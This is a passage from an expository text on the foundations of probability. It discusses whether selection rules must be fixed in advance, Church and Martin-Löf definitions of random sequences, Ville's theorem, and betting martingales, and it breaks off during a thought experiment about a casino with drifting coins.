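If choosing the rules afterwards is a problem because the sequence could not have failed, requiring the rules to be chosen beforehand may not be quite right. Three cases help to test this requirement.

#### A trivial family, fixed in advance

Suppose someone announces only the rule "take every place" before the first toss. This meets the requirement to choose the rules in advance, but every sequence with a limiting frequency will pass.

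The million lists made by tossing coins are a less obvious example. We can draw them up years before seeing any outcomes, and the doubled record and the alternating sequence will still pass them. So it is not enough to fix the family of rules in advance. The rules must also be able to detect the kind of irregularity that matters for the problem. If the problem concerns two ones in a row, a million arbitrary lists do not replace the rule about even places after a one.

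#### A sensible family, chosen late by someone who has not seen the data

A statistician who knows the scoring system for best-of-three sets, but has not looked at the record of last year's games, can write down our five rules today, even though the games are over. If the frequencies had been different under some of the rules, the statistician would still have found out, so a pass means as much as it would have a year ago.

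The computer scientists Gurevich and Passmore (2011), in *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly*, make the same point about improbable events. Statistical hypothesis testing relies on an old rule, usually named after the nineteenth-century French scholar Antoine Cournot, that an event of very small probability will not happen. As it stands the rule is false, because improbable things happen all the time. Any card we draw from a pack had probability 1/52 of being drawn, and any record we get from 41 tosses had probability $2^{-41}$. The usual repair is to require that the event be specified beforehand. *The universal measure of probabilistically nonrandom objects* (2026) calls it the central principle in applying probability that we do not expect to observe a "pre-specified event" of small probability, and Shafer and Vovk (2006) speak of an event singled out in advance.

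Gurevich and Passmore first require that somebody specify the event before the trial, then weaken this requirement. In their example, Passmore draws the king of spades from a pack. If nobody named a card, we are not surprised. If Passmore announced the king of spades beforehand, we suspect a magic trick. But suppose Gurevich names the king of spades after the draw, without having seen the card or communicated with Passmore. We are as surprised as if Passmore had announced it beforehand, and rightly, since the probability of a match is 1/52 in either case. So they require only that somebody specify the event independently of how the trial turned out.

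Van Lambalgen reaches a similar view about single selection rules in *Roots of Randomness*. He argues that physical independence between the process that generates the sequence and the process that determines the selection is fundamental. He would even accept selections made on a whim, as long as the person has no "prognostic or telepathic abilities". The proviso about prognosis shows that choosing early does not ensure independence if the person can foresee the results, and the same ought to hold for someone who chooses a whole family of rules.

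#### A family fixed in advance by someone who knows the outcomes

An observer can fit the selection rules to a sequence after seeing only its beginning. Suppose an observer watches a machine print 0 1 0 1 … for a thousand terms. Before the next term appears, the observer publishes the family "every $k$th place, for odd $k$" and invites everybody to test the machine on it. The first thousand terms have no effect on any limiting frequency, so strictly speaking, the test uses only terms that the observer had not seen. If the machine keeps alternating, it will pass. But the observer picked these rules because an alternating sequence passes them. If the machine had been printing 0 0 1 0 0 1 …, the observer would have left out the multiples of 3 instead of the multiples of 2, and the machine would have passed again.

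Vervoort's engineer Bob is in an even better position than the observer because he builds the machine that knocks a die about in a fixed order. He can publish a family of selection rules before the first throw and know that the recorded results will pass as random under them.

These cases suggest that choosing the rules before the outcomes is a stand-in for two requirements. The rules must bear on the problem, and their choice must not depend on the outcomes, whether someone has read them or knows how they will come out. A family fixed beforehand can still be useless, and one chosen afterwards can be good. As with Kamke's list, we can ask whether we would have chosen the same family if the outcomes had been different. We would have chosen the same five rules for the best-of-three set, but not the same odd values of $k$.

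The contextual approach doesn't remove the danger of fitting the rules to the sequence if people can choose the question afterwards, because they can fit the question instead. For example, someone could study the sequence made from two coins and a device, find that it passes the rules for pairs but not those for sets of three, and then say they are interested only in pairs. The result about pairs would still be true, and useful to anyone who really cares about pairs, but it would give no reason to trust the sequence for a different question.

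### Naming the hypothesis first

Philosophers had argued about a similar question before von Mises. In *A Theory of Probable Inference* (1883), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce set out a rule of "predesignation", which requires anyone inferring from a sample how common a feature is to name the feature before examining the sample. Peirce took the first five poets in a biographical dictionary and listed their ages at death, which were 48, 76, 84, 48 and 45. For each age, the difference between the two digits leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. Peirce found two more arithmetical properties that all five ages shared, and remarked that there was no reason at all to expect the next poet's age to have these properties.

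Of the eighty numbers from 20 to 99, 29 have the property of the digits. If every age in that range were equally likely, five poets would all have it with probability $(29/80)^5$, or about 1 in 160. That would be remarkable for a property named in advance. But anyone who tries 160 such properties can expect about one of them to fit, and Peirce was obviously free to try as many as he liked.

The economist John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), thought Peirce had put the emphasis in the wrong place. He argued that facts support a hypothesis equally well whether somebody thought of it before or after examining them. People are right to be more impressed by a hypothesis that came first, but only because somebody who proposes one beforehand usually has other grounds for it, while a hypothesis made to fit the facts may have nothing else in its favour.

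Keynes and Peirce both seem to me partly right. Keynes is right that the date doesn't matter in itself, as the example of the statistician with last year's games shows. Peirce is right that how a person found the hypothesis matters, because we have to know how many others they would have accepted. We can't learn that from the poets' ages, so we have to know something about Peirce.

Gurevich and Passmore face the hardest form of this problem because they want to deal with cases whose outcome everybody already knows. In one real case, Nicholas Caputo, a Democrat and the clerk of Essex County, New Jersey, drew lots for decades to decide which party would get the top line on the ballot, and the Democrats won 40 of 41 draws. Gurevich and Passmore propose to test the event "at most one draw went against the Democrats". Of the $2^{41}$ possible records, 42 fit this description, so if each draw was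 an even chance, the probability is about 1 in 52 billion.

Nobody named that event in advance. Gurevich and Passmore justify it by its simplicity, since some descriptions are so short that somebody could naturally have written them down beforehand. They recognise that simplicity depends on the language. The English phrase "all tosses but the last one came up heads" has 41 characters, counting spaces, so it is no shorter than a full record of 41 tosses. They therefore first describe the case in a small logical vocabulary that contains only what is relevant, here the elections, the two parties and who got the top line, and then ask for an event with a short definition in those terms. They want the vocabulary to be small because too many events have short definitions in a rich one.

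This procedure combines relevance and independence. In another of their examples, the president of a state lottery has to explain why his wife won with three tickets out of more than ten million. He protests that somebody had to win, and that a stranger with three tickets would have been no more likely to. But anybody could have written down the event "a close relative or friend of the organiser wins" knowing only who ran the lottery. If twenty such people had three tickets each, the probability of that event would be 60 in ten million. Most winners would not have belonged to any group that the organiser had a reason to favour.

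The defence from simplicity works because there are few short descriptions. If there are $M$ events that we would have found equally suspicious, each with probability at most $q$, then the probability that at least one happens is at most $Mq$. Even if we would have been just as suspicious of a million other patterns in Caputo's draws, the bound is only about 1 in 52,000. For Peirce's 160 properties, the bound is about 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

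This defence protects only against people who want to show that a sequence is not random. A fair coin seldom fails a simple test, so a failure is suspicious even when we found the test late. But the person in Derr and Williamson's objection wants to call a sequence random, and a non-random sequence can pass any number of simple tests. For example, the alternating sequence passes every test that selects each $k$th place for odd $k$. Someone who wants to call a sequence random can therefore choose, after seeing it, a family of rules that is infinite and easy to describe, so we still have to ask how they chose the rules.

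There is good practical reason to insist on a date, even if the date isn't what matters in principle. Gurevich and Passmore say that, ideally, whoever sets up the test knows nothing about the outcome, and that if no such person is available we should try to put ourselves in their shoes. This is difficult, and other people can't check whether we managed it, but they can check that a document existed before the first toss. The document shows only that its author had not yet seen the results. If it listed only the odd values of $k$, we would still want to know why it left out the even ones.

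## Is there one family of rules that is right for every problem?

If everybody used the same family of rules for every problem, nobody could choose the rules to fit a particular sequence. The family would need to be rich enough to catch every pattern that matters while still letting some sequences pass. Reichenbach, Popper and Copeland proposed such a family between 1928 and 1935, and Church proposed a much larger one in 1940.

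### Waiting for a block

Reichenbach, Popper and Copeland independently arrived at essentially the same rules, each of which selects every term that comes right after a given string. We can call them block rules. There is one for each finite string, and the empty string gives the rule "take every term".

The sequences that pass all block rules are those in which every string appears as often as it would in independent tosses. To see why, let $f(w)$ be the limiting frequency of the string $w$, meaning the share of places where a copy of $w$ begins. The share of those copies that a one follows is $f(w1)/f(w)$. The rule for $w$ selects exactly the terms after these copies, so the sequence passes if this ratio is $p$. Hence

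$$f(w1)=p\,f(w),\qquad f(w0)=(1-p)\,f(w).$$

Starting from $f(1)=p$, we get $f(11)=p^2$, then $f(110)=p^2(1-p)$, and so on for every string. Conversely, if all strings have these frequencies, all the ratios are right and the sequence passes.

For $p=1/2$, every string of length $k$ must have frequency $2^{-k}$. If we put a binary point in front of the sequence and read it as a number between 0 and 1, the sequence passes the block rules exactly when the number is normal in base 2. The mathematician Émile Borel had already studied normal numbers in 1909.

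Champernowne's sequence 0 1 00 01 10 11 000 … is normal, although a short program can print it. Consider the stretch that contains all the strings of length $n$, which has $n2^n$ terms. A block of length $k$ can begin at $n-k+1$ positions inside a string, and for each position exactly $2^{n-k}$ of the strings have the block there. The copies inside strings therefore make up a share

$$\frac{(n-k+1)\,2^{n-k}}{n\,2^n}=\Bigl(1-\frac{k-1}{n}\Bigr)2^{-k}$$

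of the places. Copies that run across the join between two strings add at most $(k-1)/n$. Both corrections vanish as $n$ grows, which leaves $2^{-k}$. In the stretch 000 001 010 011 100 101 110 111, for example, the block 11 occurs four times inside strings and twice across joins, which is six times in 24 places.

The frequencies must also approach the right values partway through a stretch. In the first half of each stretch every string begins with 0, so the share of ones there is only $(n-1)/2n$, which is 1/3 for $n=3$ and 0.495 for $n=100$. The imbalance shrinks because the leading digits, which change slowly, make up a smaller and smaller part of each string, while the later digits run through all their combinations many times.

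Block rules fail to exclude more than just predictable sequences. Suppose we start with any sequence that passes them all and write a 1 at every prime place. Primes make up about 7.8% of the first million places and 5.1% of the first billion, and their share keeps shrinking towards 0. The change therefore does not affect the limiting frequency of any string, and the new sequence still passes every block rule, even though a gambler who bets on 1 at the prime places wins every time.

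### Every rule a computer can carry out

In *On the Concept of a Random Sequence*, Church proposed the family of all rules that can be calculated, which includes the block rules and the prime places. A rule belongs to this family if some computer program, given the terms so far, always outputs "take" or "skip" after finitely many steps.

Church encoded the terms so far as a whole number. Let $b_1=1$ and $b_{n+1}=2b_n+x_n$. For Vitányi's flips, which begin 1 0 0 1, this gives 1, 3, 6, 12, 25. In binary, 25 is 11001, a 1 followed by the four flips. A selection rule is a function $\varphi$ on whole numbers that selects the $n$th term if $\varphi(b_n)=1$. A sequence is *Church random* if it has a limiting frequency $p$ and every computable $\varphi$ that selects infinitely many terms gives a subsequence with limiting frequency $p$.

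If we allowed all functions, $\varphi$ could reproduce Kamke's list by counting the binary digits of $b_n$ to find $n$ and then returning $x_n$. Church's restriction excludes this function unless a program can compute the sequence $x$.

Church gave two reasons for the restriction. A roulette player cannot use a betting system, even an explicitly defined one, without a way of calculating when to bet. Likewise, a scientist cannot predict a phenomenon if no calculable function even approximates its law. Church used his own 1936 definition of "calculable", which Alan Turing had shown to be equivalent to calculation by an idealised machine.

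Programs are finite texts, so the family is countable, and the theorems of Wald and Doob guarantee that Church random sequences exist. But no program can print one with $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, for the same reason that no formula can give the terms of a collective. Church concluded that any existence proof for his sequences must be non-constructive.

A computer can't follow Wald's recipe, which builds a sequence term by term, for all the computable rules. The recipe requires a list of the rules, and to make that list a program would have to separate the programs that always answer from those that sometimes run forever. No program can do this, because with such a list a computer could use the recipe to print a sequence that passes every computable rule. Some computable rule would then select only the ones in that sequence, so the sequence would fail that rule.

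Church also suggested studying a smaller family, the primitive recursive rules. These are roughly the rules that can be programmed using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. A program can list these rules, so Wald's recipe does produce a sequence that passes them all.

| Family | Can a program list the rules? | Can a program print a sequence that passes? | A selection outside the family |
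|---|---|---|---|
| Block rules | Yes | Yes, for example Champernowne's | Prime places |
| Primitive recursive rules | Yes | Yes, by Wald's recipe | The rule that predicts the recipe's sequence |
| All computable rules | No | No | Tosses of a second coin |

One argument for Church's family is that it does not depend on the choice of language. Wald had considered the rules definable in some fixed system of logic, which generally makes the requirement for randomness stricter. Church objected that the choice of system is arbitrary. Computable rules avoid this problem because the different definitions of calculation all give the same functions.

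Church's family is also closed under combination. If one program selects terms from a sequence and another selects from the result, a third program can run both and decide whether to select each term before it appears. So a computable selection from a Church random sequence is again Church random, as von Mises' theory requires for collectives. The block rules are not closed in this way, because a combination of two of them may depend on a term that appeared arbitrarily long ago.

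Church acknowledged that his definition made simple questions about tossing a coin depend on powerful non-constructive methods, which he called "dubious." He argued that any stricter definition would have the same drawback, and that no weaker one could even approximately capture what von Mises intended.

### The second coin again

Van Lambalgen argues in *Roots of Randomness* that computable rules do not cover even two coins tossed together. Multiplying the coins' probabilities to get the chance of two heads is justified only if the first coin's frequency of heads stays the same on the tosses where the second coin lands heads. Selecting those tosses requires a rule that depends on the second coin, and no program can compute how that coin will land. So if a magnet makes two fair coins always land alike, each coin's record can still be Church random by itself.

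A defender of Church can reply that we should apply the definition to both records at once. If we write the results alternately, the magnetised coins produce the doubled record 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 …, which fails the computable rule "take the even places that follow a one". I think this reply works for any two coins we have thought of combining. But we would then need to decide which records to combine from the world's many coins, dice and roulette wheels, and Church's definition does not help with that decision.

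A computable rule is also not guaranteed to have the physical independence that van Lambalgen regards as fundamental. As far as we know, computable rules are independent of an ordinary coin. But if someone used a program to control how a coin falls, a rule that ran the same program would be computable but not independent of that coin.

Another objection to Church's family is that it contains only countably many rules. We saw that a list of places chosen by tossing a fair coin leaves a limiting frequency unchanged with probability 1. Since there are only countably many programs, it is also true with probability 1 that no program can calculate the list. So almost all the lists that leave the frequency unchanged lie outside Church's family. Van Lambalgen thinks that almost every subsequence of a collective should itself be a collective, and finds it implausible that a satisfactory definition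 would guarantee this for only countably many of them.

He also remarks that the family might already be much too large. This is easy to believe, because it includes rules whose programs would take longer than the age of the universe to decide whether to select the first toss.

If van Lambalgen is right, no fixed set of functions can be the correct family for every coin, because whether a selection leaves the frequency unchanged depends on how the selection and the coin are connected. Church asked a narrower question: whether any program that sees only the earlier terms can change the frequency by selecting terms. For every infinite sequence, this question has a definite answer that is the same for everyone.

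### Martin-Löf's universal test

Martin-Löf (1966), in *The Definition of Random Sequences*, dropped selection rules and worked directly with sets of measure zero. He required that a computer program be able to list the finite beginnings that cover such a set.

A *Martin-Löf test* is a program that lists beginnings of sequences to reject at levels $m=1,2,3,\ldots$, with a total probability of at most $2^{-m}$ at level $m$. If it rejects a sequence at one level, it must also reject it at all earlier levels. A sequence fails the test if the test rejects it at every level, and it is random if it passes all such tests. For fair coins, one test rejects at level $m$ only the sequences that start with the first $m$ terms of 0 1 0 1 …, which have probability $2^{-m}$. The alternating sequence fails this test, and every other computable sequence fails a similar one.

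Martin-Löf then proved that a single test does the work of all the others. Although no program can list the computable selection rules, a program can list these tests. A test only has to name what it rejects, so a program that gets stuck does no harm, and we can cut off any program that is about to exceed its allowance. The universal test rejects at level $m$ whatever the first test on the list rejects at level $m+1$, the second at level $m+2$, and so on. The total probability is at most

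$$2^{-(m+1)}+2^{-(m+2)}+2^{-(m+3)}+\dots=2^{-m}.$$

A sequence that fails any test on the list therefore fails the universal test too.

Every sequence that is random in this sense is also Church random, as Zaffora Blando's chart of the known implications shows. The converse is false. Ville found the reason in the 1930s, when he constructed sequences that pass a whole family of selection rules but break another law of probability. Martin-Löf's tests also cover such laws. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), we can strengthen every theorem of probability theory by replacing "with probability one" with "for all Martin-Löf random sequences".

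Martin-Löf needed no probabilities to define randomness for a coin of unknown bias. He compared each string only with others of the same length and number of ones, and let a test at level $m$ reject at most a fraction $2^{-m}$ of the strings in each such group. He identified von Mises' collectives with the infinite sequences that pass. Von Mises had to assume that a collective has a limiting frequency, but Martin-Löf could prove it. The ones are spread fairly evenly in most strings of a group, so a test can reject the small minority in which the frequency still swings widely after many terms.

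Landsman (2023) argues in *Typical = random* that Martin-Löf randomness relies on a prior probability measure, which reverses von Mises' maxim of "first the collective, then the probability". Landsman seems right in substance. A test can count strings without naming a measure, but if it gives equal weight to all strings with the same number of ones, it already treats them as equally probable.

### Do the definitions have a winner?

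Delahaye (1991), in *Le concept de suite aléatoire et la thèse de Church*, drew a parallel between the Church–Turing thesis and a "Martin-Löf thesis". The Church–Turing thesis is that Turing's machines can calculate exactly what people can calculate by following rules, and the Martin-Löf thesis is that a sequence is intuitively random exactly when it is Martin-Löf random. Delahaye thought there were conclusive arguments for Martin-Löf's definition, though he also discussed some remaining doubts.

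The main argument for a single family is that very different definitions pick out the same sequences. In the 1970s Claus-Peter Schnorr and Gregory Chaitin showed that a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when no program can compress its beginnings by more than some fixed number of bits. The idea behind compression is old. *Random sequences, incompleteness and information* (2025) opens its discussion with Leibniz's remark that what follows an extremely complex rule passes for random. A third definition, in terms of gamblers who try to get rich, picks out the same sequences.

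Zaffora Blando replies that this agreement is less impressive than it looks, because several rival definitions also have equivalent versions in terms of tests, compression and betting. She suggests that Martin-Löf's definition benefited from being the first for which anyone found all three.

Schnorr thought that Martin-Löf's definition excludes too many sequences. In Martin-Löf's tests, the probability of rejection at each level need not be computable. A sequence might therefore fail a test in a way that no computable method could detect, and Schnorr wanted to count such a sequence as random. But Daniel Osherson and Scott Weinstein thought in 2008 that the definition admits too many sequences. For some Martin-Löf random sequences, a program can guess each term and revise the guess finitely many times until it is right. Osherson and Weinstein considered this much structure incompatible with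 randomness and preferred a stricter notion called weak 2-randomness.

*Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (2020) describes a series of even stricter notions, called $n$-randomness, in which the tests may use an "oracle" that supplies answers no program could calculate.

Porter (2012), in *Mathematical and Philosophical Perspectives on Algorithmic Randomness*, argues that anyone who defends one definition as the correct one must describe the intuitive conception of randomness precisely enough to show that their definition fits it and the others do not. He calls this the "Justificatory Challenge". Porter instead argues that no definition both yields a definite collection of random sequences and captures everything mathematicians have found significant about randomness, a view he calls the "No-Thesis Thesis".

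Porter went further in *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016), arguing that fit with an intuitive conception is the wrong standard for a definition of randomness. He would instead judge a definition by how well it captures typical behaviour in a theorem that holds "almost everywhere", so different theorems can call for different definitions. For example, every increasing function has a slope at almost every point. The points where all computable increasing functions have a slope are exactly the "computably random" ones, a weaker notion than Martin-Löf's. If we also admit computable functions that rise and fall by a limited total amount, the points are exactly the Martin-Löf random ones.

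Defenders of Martin-Löf answer that his definition behaves best overall. *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness* (2016) calls it central for this reason. Zaffora Blando tests the claim against a list of desirable properties compiled by the mathematician Jason Rute. Two of them concern programs that transform sequences of fair tosses into other sequences of fair tosses. Such a program should turn every random sequence into a random one, and every random result should come from some random sequence. Martin-Löf randomness is the weakest notion in the field that has both properties. Schnorr's notion has only the first, but it does nearly as well on the rest of the list. Zaffora Blando concludes that several definitions are legitimate.

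I think the comparison with computability favours Porter. Church's and Turing's definitions of calculation cover the same functions, so nobody had to choose between them. The definitions of randomness cover different sequences, and if one of them behaves well, that is a reason to use it but doesn't prove the others mistaken. Landsman, who bases an approach to physics on a generalised form of Martin-Löf randomness, also accepts that there is no single concept of randomness, even among the algorithmic ones.

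Van Lambalgen's objection would remain even if everybody accepted Martin-Löf's definition. Supporters of the thesis mean it as a claim about a mathematical notion and, as Zaffora Blando stresses, not as an account of physical chance. Von Mises wanted a theory of actual coins and populations. Van Lambalgen judges Martin-Löf's definition "rather more arbitrary" than von Mises', because the extra laws it imposes make sense only to people who do not define probability as frequency.

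### A universal family and a short record

For infinite sequences, a universal family prevents people from choosing the rules after seeing the sequence. The alternating sequence fails Church's rules and Martin-Löf's test, and nobody can drop the rules with even $k$ to make it pass. The protection is much weaker for the finite records people have in practice.

Every finite list of places is computable, so Church's family contains Kamke's list for Vitányi's 26 flips and the corresponding list for any other finite record. If a finite record had to keep its frequency under all of Church's rules, only records of all ones or all zeros would pass, so we have to limit the rules, as Kolmogorov did.

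Martin-Löf also defined a universal test for finite strings, but its result depends on the order in which we list the tests. At level $m$, the universal test uses the 30th test on the list at level $m+30$. At that level, the 30th test may reject at most $2^{26-(m+30)}$ strings of length 26, which is less than one, so it rejects none. Moving a test on the list does not change which infinite sequences count as random, because it shifts the levels only by a fixed amount. But with 26 flips, someone who orders the list after seeing the record can place the tests it fails so far down that they have no effect.

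## Is a sequence that passes every rule in a fixed family random enough?

Jean Ville, a student of Fréchet's from Paris, heard Popper and Wald speak about collectives at Menger's seminar. According to Bienvenu and colleagues, he had learned in France that probability theory connects to the world only through predictions with probability 1 or very close to it. One of these is that the frequency of heads settles at 1/2, which von Mises had built into his definition. Ville asked whether collectives also satisfy the others. In 1936 he announced that they need not, and the proof appeared in his 1939 thesis.

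Ville proved that for any countable family of selection rules, there is a sequence with limiting frequency 1/2 that is random relative to the family, but in which the proportion of ones never falls below 1/2.

We have already met a sequence like this. Wald's recipe, applied to the rules "take the prime places" and "take the term after a one", began

1 1 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 1 1 0.

If we subtract the number of zeros so far from the number of ones so far, we get the lead of the ones:

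1 2 1 0 1 2 3 2 3 4 3 2 1 2 1 0 1 2 3 2.

Each of the recipe's four groups starts with a 1 and then alternates, so its 1s either equal its 0s or outnumber them by one. The total lead of 1s over 0s therefore always stays between zero and four. Fréchet presented Ville's result at Geneva with Wald present, but did not point out that Wald's own construction already has this property.

### How far a fair coin should swing

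Twenty tosses like these are not suspicious, because a fair coin keeps the ones level or ahead throughout twenty tosses about 18% of the time. The probability falls to 8% for a hundred tosses and about 1 in 1,250 for a million. It keeps shrinking towards 0, so an endless record in which the ones never fall behind has probability 0.

The law of the iterated logarithm is a much more precise statement of how a fair coin behaves. Let $S_n$ be the number of ones in the first $n$ tosses, and let

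$$B_n=\sqrt{\tfrac12\,n\,\ln\ln n}.$$

With probability 1, the surplus $S_n-n/2$ comes close to $+B_n$ infinitely often and close to $-B_n$ infinitely often, and goes clearly beyond those limits only finitely often. More exactly, for any $\alpha<1$ it passes both $\alpha B_n$ and $-\alpha B_n$ infinitely often, and for any $\alpha>1$ its size exceeds $\alpha B_n$ only finitely many times. (For a coin with probability $p$ of a one, replace $n/2$ by $np$ and the 1/2 under the root by $2p(1-p)$.)

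After a million tosses $B_n$ is about 1,150, or 0.11% of the tosses. After a trillion it is about 1.3 million, or 0.00013%. So the frequency tends to 1/2, but the gap between the counts of ones and zeros keeps swinging more widely in both directions.

Ville's sequence breaks the law because its surplus never goes below 0, so it never comes near $-B_n$. The sequence from Wald's recipe also breaks the law on the other side, because its surplus never exceeds two. Its frequency therefore stays much closer to 1/2 than a real coin's would.

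### Building one for infinitely many rules

The recipe with four groups works for any finite family. In *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville*, Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein (2018) explain what can go wrong if we simply add rules as we go along. Suppose rule 2 rarely selects a term, and whenever it does, a rule we have just added selects the same term. Then every term rule 2 selects starts a new group. Each new group starts with a 1, so rule 2 selects only ones.

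Their remedy is to make each rule serve long enough among the old groups before it can appear with newer rules.

1. Number the rules, with "take every term" as rule 1. At level $i$, only rules 1 to $i$ count.
2. Give each rule a quota of $3^i$ places at level $i$.
3. Before writing a term, see which rules would take it. Assign the place to the lowest level at which one of those rules counts and still has some quota left.
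4. The rules that count at that level and take the place form its group. Write 1 if the group has had an even number of members so far, and 0 otherwise.

(Lieb and colleagues start each group with a 0, so their sequences lean towards zeros.)

For every rule in the family that selects infinitely many terms, the frequency of ones among the selected terms tends to 1/2. Apart from a few early terms, the rule's selection consists of complete groups, each with at most one surplus 1. By the time the rule first selects a term at level 21, it has selected at least $3^{20}$ terms, about 3.5 billion, while rules 1 to 21 can form only $2^{21}$ groups, about 2.1 million. The number of possible groups doubles from one level to the next while the quota triples, so the surplus becomes negligible relative to the number of terms selected. In the whole sequence, there are never fewer ones than zeros at any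 point.

If the quotas grow faster than $3^i$, the surplus can stay below a constant multiple of any chosen power of $n$, such as $n^{0.01}$. Lieb and colleagues contrast this with the fluctuations of a real coin, which exceed $\sqrt n$ infinitely often.

### A gambler who can vary the stakes

Ville proposed to replace selection rules with betting strategies. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and, before each toss, stakes any part of the current capital on either side at even odds. Borrowing is not allowed. If $m(x)$ is the capital after the results $x$, fair odds mean that

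$$m(x)=\frac{m(x0)+m(x1)}{2},\qquad m(x)\ge 0,$$

where $x0$ and $x1$ are $x$ followed by a 0 or a 1. Ville called such a function a martingale, an old name for the system of doubling the bet after every loss. A martingale wins against a sequence if the capital grows beyond every limit.

A gambler betting on the twenty terms above might stake everything on a one whenever the counts of ones and zeros are level, and otherwise not bet. The counts are level at the start, after place 4 and after place 16, so the gambler bets on places 1, 5 and 17. All three are ones, so the capital grows from 1 to 2, then 4, then 8. Before place 5 the capital was 2, and the bet could turn it into either 4 or 0, which average 2, as the equation requires.

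This gambler has also found a selection rule, "take the next term when the counts are level", which selects only ones here and wasn't in our family of two. If we admit every rule a computer can carry out, as Church did, the sequence must pass this rule too, along with similar rules that wait for a lead of one, two or any other number. So in a Church random sequence that never has more zeros than ones, the lead of ones cannot keep returning to a lowest value. It must grow without limit, although it remains tiny compared with the number of tosses.

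If ones never fall behind zeros in such a sequence and their lead grows without limit, a gambler can get rich by betting on it. Bienvenu and Shen (2018), in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, describe the strategy of staking 1 on a one at every toss. The gambler's capital is always 1 plus the lead, so it never runs out and eventually exceeds any given amount. But the average gain per bet tends to 0. If the lead is about 1,000 after a million tosses, for example, the average gain is about a thousandth. Von Mises counted a betting system as successful only if its average gain did not tend to 0, so this one would not qualify.

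The same strategy wins against all leaning sequences whose lead grows without limit. For the others, we need one strategy for each pair of a possible lowest lead and a time after which the lead never drops below it. There are countably many such pairs, so the gambler can divide the starting capital among the strategies (half to the first, a quarter to the second, and so on) and use each with its own share. The total grows without limit if any of the shares does. Barmpalias, Fang and Lewis-Pye (2019), in *Monotonous betting strategies in warped casinos*, note that the gambler never has to change sides.

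Varying the stakes does matter elsewhere. Suppose a selection rule picks out terms of which 60% are ones. A gambler who stakes a tenth of the current capital on a one at each of these terms multiplies it by

$$1.1^{60}\times 0.9^{40}\approx 4.5$$

for every hundred bets. In this way martingales can exploit any sequence that fails a selection rule, as well as sequences like Ville's that pass.

### What the critics concluded

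On these grounds, Fréchet and Ville objected that von Mises' theory is weaker than Kolmogorov's, that collectives are poor models of chance, and that selection rules do not cover all gambling systems. Von Mises replied in the Geneva proceedings, "I accept this theorem, but I do not see an objection in it." He also admitted that he did not understand Ville's theory of martingales. Paul Lévy, a leading probabilist of the time, wrote to Fréchet in 1964 that he had never quite understood the definition either.

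Von Mises had reason not to worry about one-sided sequences, because he had long accepted that a result of probability 0 can occur infinitely often in a collective. The frequency of such a result can only approach 0 from above.

Wald protested at Geneva that people who had attacked the theory for excluding some sequences were now attacking it for not excluding enough. He doubted that every law about infinite sequences deserves the same status as the convergence of frequencies, but he offered a way to enforce other laws too. A selection rule is *singular* if the set of sequences from which it selects infinitely many terms has measure zero. A collective is "strong" in Wald's sense if no singular rule in the family selects infinitely many terms from it.

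For any property of probability 0, there is a singular rule that selects infinitely many terms from every sequence with that property. We can build one from a martingale whose capital grows without limit on those sequences, by selecting the next term each time the capital first passes another whole number. The rule is singular because a gambler who starts with 1 has a chance of at most $1/C$ of ever reaching $C$, so the capital grows without limit with probability 0. Bienvenu and colleagues remark that the idea threatens to make frequencies unnecessary to the theory, since a single singular rule could replace all the other requirements, including the law of large numbers. Nobody developed the idea further, but in hindsight it was a good one, because the strong collectives for computable singular rules are exactly the Martin-Löf random sequences.

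Wald's idea also exposes a weakness in Ville's example. The ordinary rule "take the next term whenever the ones are behind" selects infinitely many terms from fair coin tosses with probability 1, but it selects none from Ville's sequence, so the sequence passes by default. Van Lambalgen uses rules of this type in *Roots of Randomness* to argue that Ville's sequences are random relative to Church's family partly for trivial reasons. We can't fix this by requiring every rule to select infinitely many terms, because no sequence can meet that requirement, as we saw with Wald's theorem.

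Van Lambalgen does not rest his defence of von Mises on this point. He takes the objections one at a time.

Ville used a second construction to argue that von Mises' theory is weaker than Kolmogorov's. It is a collective in which each term is itself an infinite sequence of tosses. Every finite beginning occurs with the right frequency (1 1 0, for instance, an eighth of the time), but the sequences whose proportion of 1s swings as far below 1/2 as the law of the iterated logarithm predicts have frequency 0 instead of 1. So the law does not follow from von Mises' axioms. Van Lambalgen replies that a version for long finite runs does follow, and that only the statement about infinite runs cannot be translated into frequencies, because limiting frequencies need not add up over infinitely many events. He regards this as an interesting fact about the law, and notes that Kolmogorov warned in 1933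 that events defined by infinitely many trials might be purely mathematical constructions.

Van Lambalgen argues that collectives account for all the statistical properties of finite records, which are the only records we ever see. A collective can still seem a poor model of chance, because its frequencies may approach their limit from one side only, and nobody expects that of a coin. If we required a limiting frequency because it has probability 1, we would have no good reason to leave out the law of the iterated logarithm, which also has probability 1. Von Mises instead assumed limits and invariance because they are enough to solve problems about finite numbers of trials. Zaffora Blando similarly reads him as looking for the least randomness that would support the frequency interpretation.

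On gambling systems, van Lambalgen concedes that Ville was right but thinks the objection "not very serious", because von Mises wanted axioms from which to derive the laws of probability, not a definition of a sequence that nobody can beat. This seems too lenient. Von Mises supported his axiom by appealing to the experience of gamblers, and gamblers have always varied their stakes. Doubling the stake after each loss is as well known to fail as waiting for a run of heads. If the casinos' long record supports invariance under selection rules, it supports Ville's stronger condition equally well. Von Mises can still use his axiom for calculation, but he can't also call it *the* principle of the excluded gambling system.

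### The casino with drifting coins

A collective could still do harm if it led somebody to a wrong prediction. Van Lambalgen tests this with a story about a crooked casino, which wins whenever a coin shows a one. The management issues a new coin every day, and the coin for day $n$ shows a one with probability

$$p_n=\tfrac12\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}}\right).$$

Suppose an inspector tosses a coin once a day forever and records the results, and the coin's bias shrinks toward zero over time. The resulting sequence is Church random with probability 1. Whichever days a selection rule picks, the bias on those days also shrinks toward zero, so the frequency of ones among them still tends to 1/2.

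Then the inspector reads Martin-Löf. The infinite notebook fails that test with probability 1, and we can see why by betting against it. A gambler who knows the formula stakes the fraction $1/\sqrt{n+1}$ of the current capital on a one on day $n$. The logarithm of the capital grows on average by about half the square of that fraction, so after many days it is about

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\dots\right).$$

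This sum has no upper limit. The gambler typically has about 16 times the starting capital after a year and about 50 times after ten, though both figures vary widely with luck.

The management responds by changing the formula to

$$p_n=\tfrac12\left(1+\frac{1}{n+1}\right).$$

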